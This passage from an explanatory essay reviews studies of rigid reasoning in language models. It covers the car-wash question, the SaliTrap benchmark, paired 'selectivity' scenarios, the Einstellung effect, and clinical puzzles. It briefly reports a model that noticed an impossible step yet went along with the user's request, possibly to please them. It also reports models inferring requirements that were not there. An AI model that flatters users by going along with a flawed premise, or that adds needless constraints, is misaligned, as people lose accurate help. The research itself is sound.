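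The models followed a general association between short distances and walking. They had no known sequence of steps to repeat, because the question was not an altered version of an earlier riddle with a published answer. The case therefore shows that following a good rule can defeat the purpose of a request, but it is weaker evidence that models rigidly repeat procedures.

In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the correct answer, to drive, in all 100 attempts with a short prompt that structured its reasoning. When the same instructions were inside two longer prompts, it succeeded in 0 of 20 attempts with one and 6 of 20 with the other. The short prompt serves as something like a competence control. The model could evidently work out the answer, but whether it did depended on the surrounding text.

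### Noticing the problem and answering anyway

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger test called SaliTrap. Each of its 1,145 questions includes an impossible step alongside numbers that suggest a calculation, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 12 models, but it pointed out the impossible step and declined to go along with it only 55% of the time. These rates don't measure how models perform in everyday use, because the researchers kept questions that a strong model had failed and rewrote those that were too easy for it.

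The most useful result, which concerns the second premise, is that GLM-5.1 noticed the problem and still complied with the request on 44% of the questions. Wu and colleagues report that it complied in 86% of the cases where it was aware of the problem, but that figure leaves out the cases where it noticed and refused. Including them lowers the figure to a little over half.

They then took such cases from four models and asked each model about the underlying fact without the original task, and each got more than 90% right. The models therefore had the knowledge, had detected the problem, and did better without the misleading task. The third premise remains open, because a model that detects the problem and calculates anyway may be following a habit or may be trying to please a user who asked for a calculation.

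### Why one correct answer isn't enough

A model can also get the car-wash question right without taking the car into account. In *The Model Says Walk*, GPT-OSS-120B favored driving for the car wash, but it only weakly favored walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. In Wunderlich's test, Perplexity's Sonar Pro sometimes answered that driving was better because walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution.

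The 100 screened scenarios deal with this by pairing each question with a nearly identical one in which the hidden requirement doesn't apply. In one pair, the only difference is that a couch becomes a lamp, which is easy to carry. The score, called selectivity, is

S = p(needed) − p(not needed)

where each p is how often the solver chooses the more demanding action, such as driving. A model that always says "drive" gets every ordinary car-wash question right but has a selectivity of zero.

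| Solver | Demanding action when needed | Demanding action when not needed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

The human figures are somewhat inflated because the same ratings were used to decide which scenarios to keep. Except on the car-wash type, where an object has to be at the destination, all ten models tested were more likely to apply a requirement that wasn't there than to miss one that was. When the question was whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the models gave the correct answer, to drive, only 46% of the time on average.

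### How people and models differ

Song and colleagues divide many reasoning failures into cases where models lack an ability that people have and cases where models repeat a human bias. The Einstellung effect doesn't fit neatly into either group, because people show it too, but often under different conditions than models do.

People who repeat the jar formula formed their set by using it successfully, whereas a model can pick one up from other people's writing without ever having solved the problem. Sets formed in a conversation seem to leave the model's ability to find other solutions intact. When Hou and Tang kept one of Olmo's earlier answers in the conversation, Olmo repeated that answer more often, by 15 or 33 points depending on how they had chosen the answer. Its success at finding the other solutions from an added clue changed by less than one point.

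Neither people's accounts of their thinking nor models' written reasoning is a reliable guide to what caused an answer. Chess players who missed the shorter mate thought they were searching widely and weren't aware of what was holding them back. Maier's students mostly left the swaying cord out of their explanations. Models can look more aware because they write their reasoning down. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash anyway, and then chose walking. But a model may write reasoning to justify an answer it was already likely to give.

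Warnings help both people and models, at least on the usual tests. Luchins's warning "Don't be blind" helped many people, and Wu and colleagues tried three warnings and checks, all of which raised models' scores on SaliTrap. However, every SaliTrap question contains an impossible step, so a model that becomes more likely to object to any question will also score higher. With paired questions, only one of twelve combinations of prompt and model produced a reliable gain in selectivity, and it was small (0.04). Asking DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most important object or place was unavailable lowered its selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53, because it began inferring requirements even where there were none.

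Luchins's experiment has the same gap. Every problem after the warning had a short solution, so people who had merely become suspicious of the formula would have done well too. A fairer test would include some problems that only the formula solves.

People and models also tend to make different kinds of errors. On the riddles, people missed tricks, while models looked for tricks that weren't there. On the paired everyday questions, both applied unnecessary requirements more often than they missed real ones, but most models did so more than the raters.

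Clinical questions allow models to be compared with trained experts, and they include cases where the best response is to ask for more information. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 questions that pair a familiar cue with a fact that rules out the usual response. In one, a patient on blood thinners was born without a brain and so can't have a brain bleed. Five physicians averaged 66%, compared with 52% for the best model.

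Newer reasoning models have since caught up. *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026) tested them on the same questions, and Claude 4.1 Opus averaged 75%. On the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, it was consistently right on 11 and consistently wrong on 5, so models don't necessarily fail the questions that experts do. However, the questions have no matched versions without the familiar cue, so we can't tell how many of the physicians' or models' errors came from a mental set.
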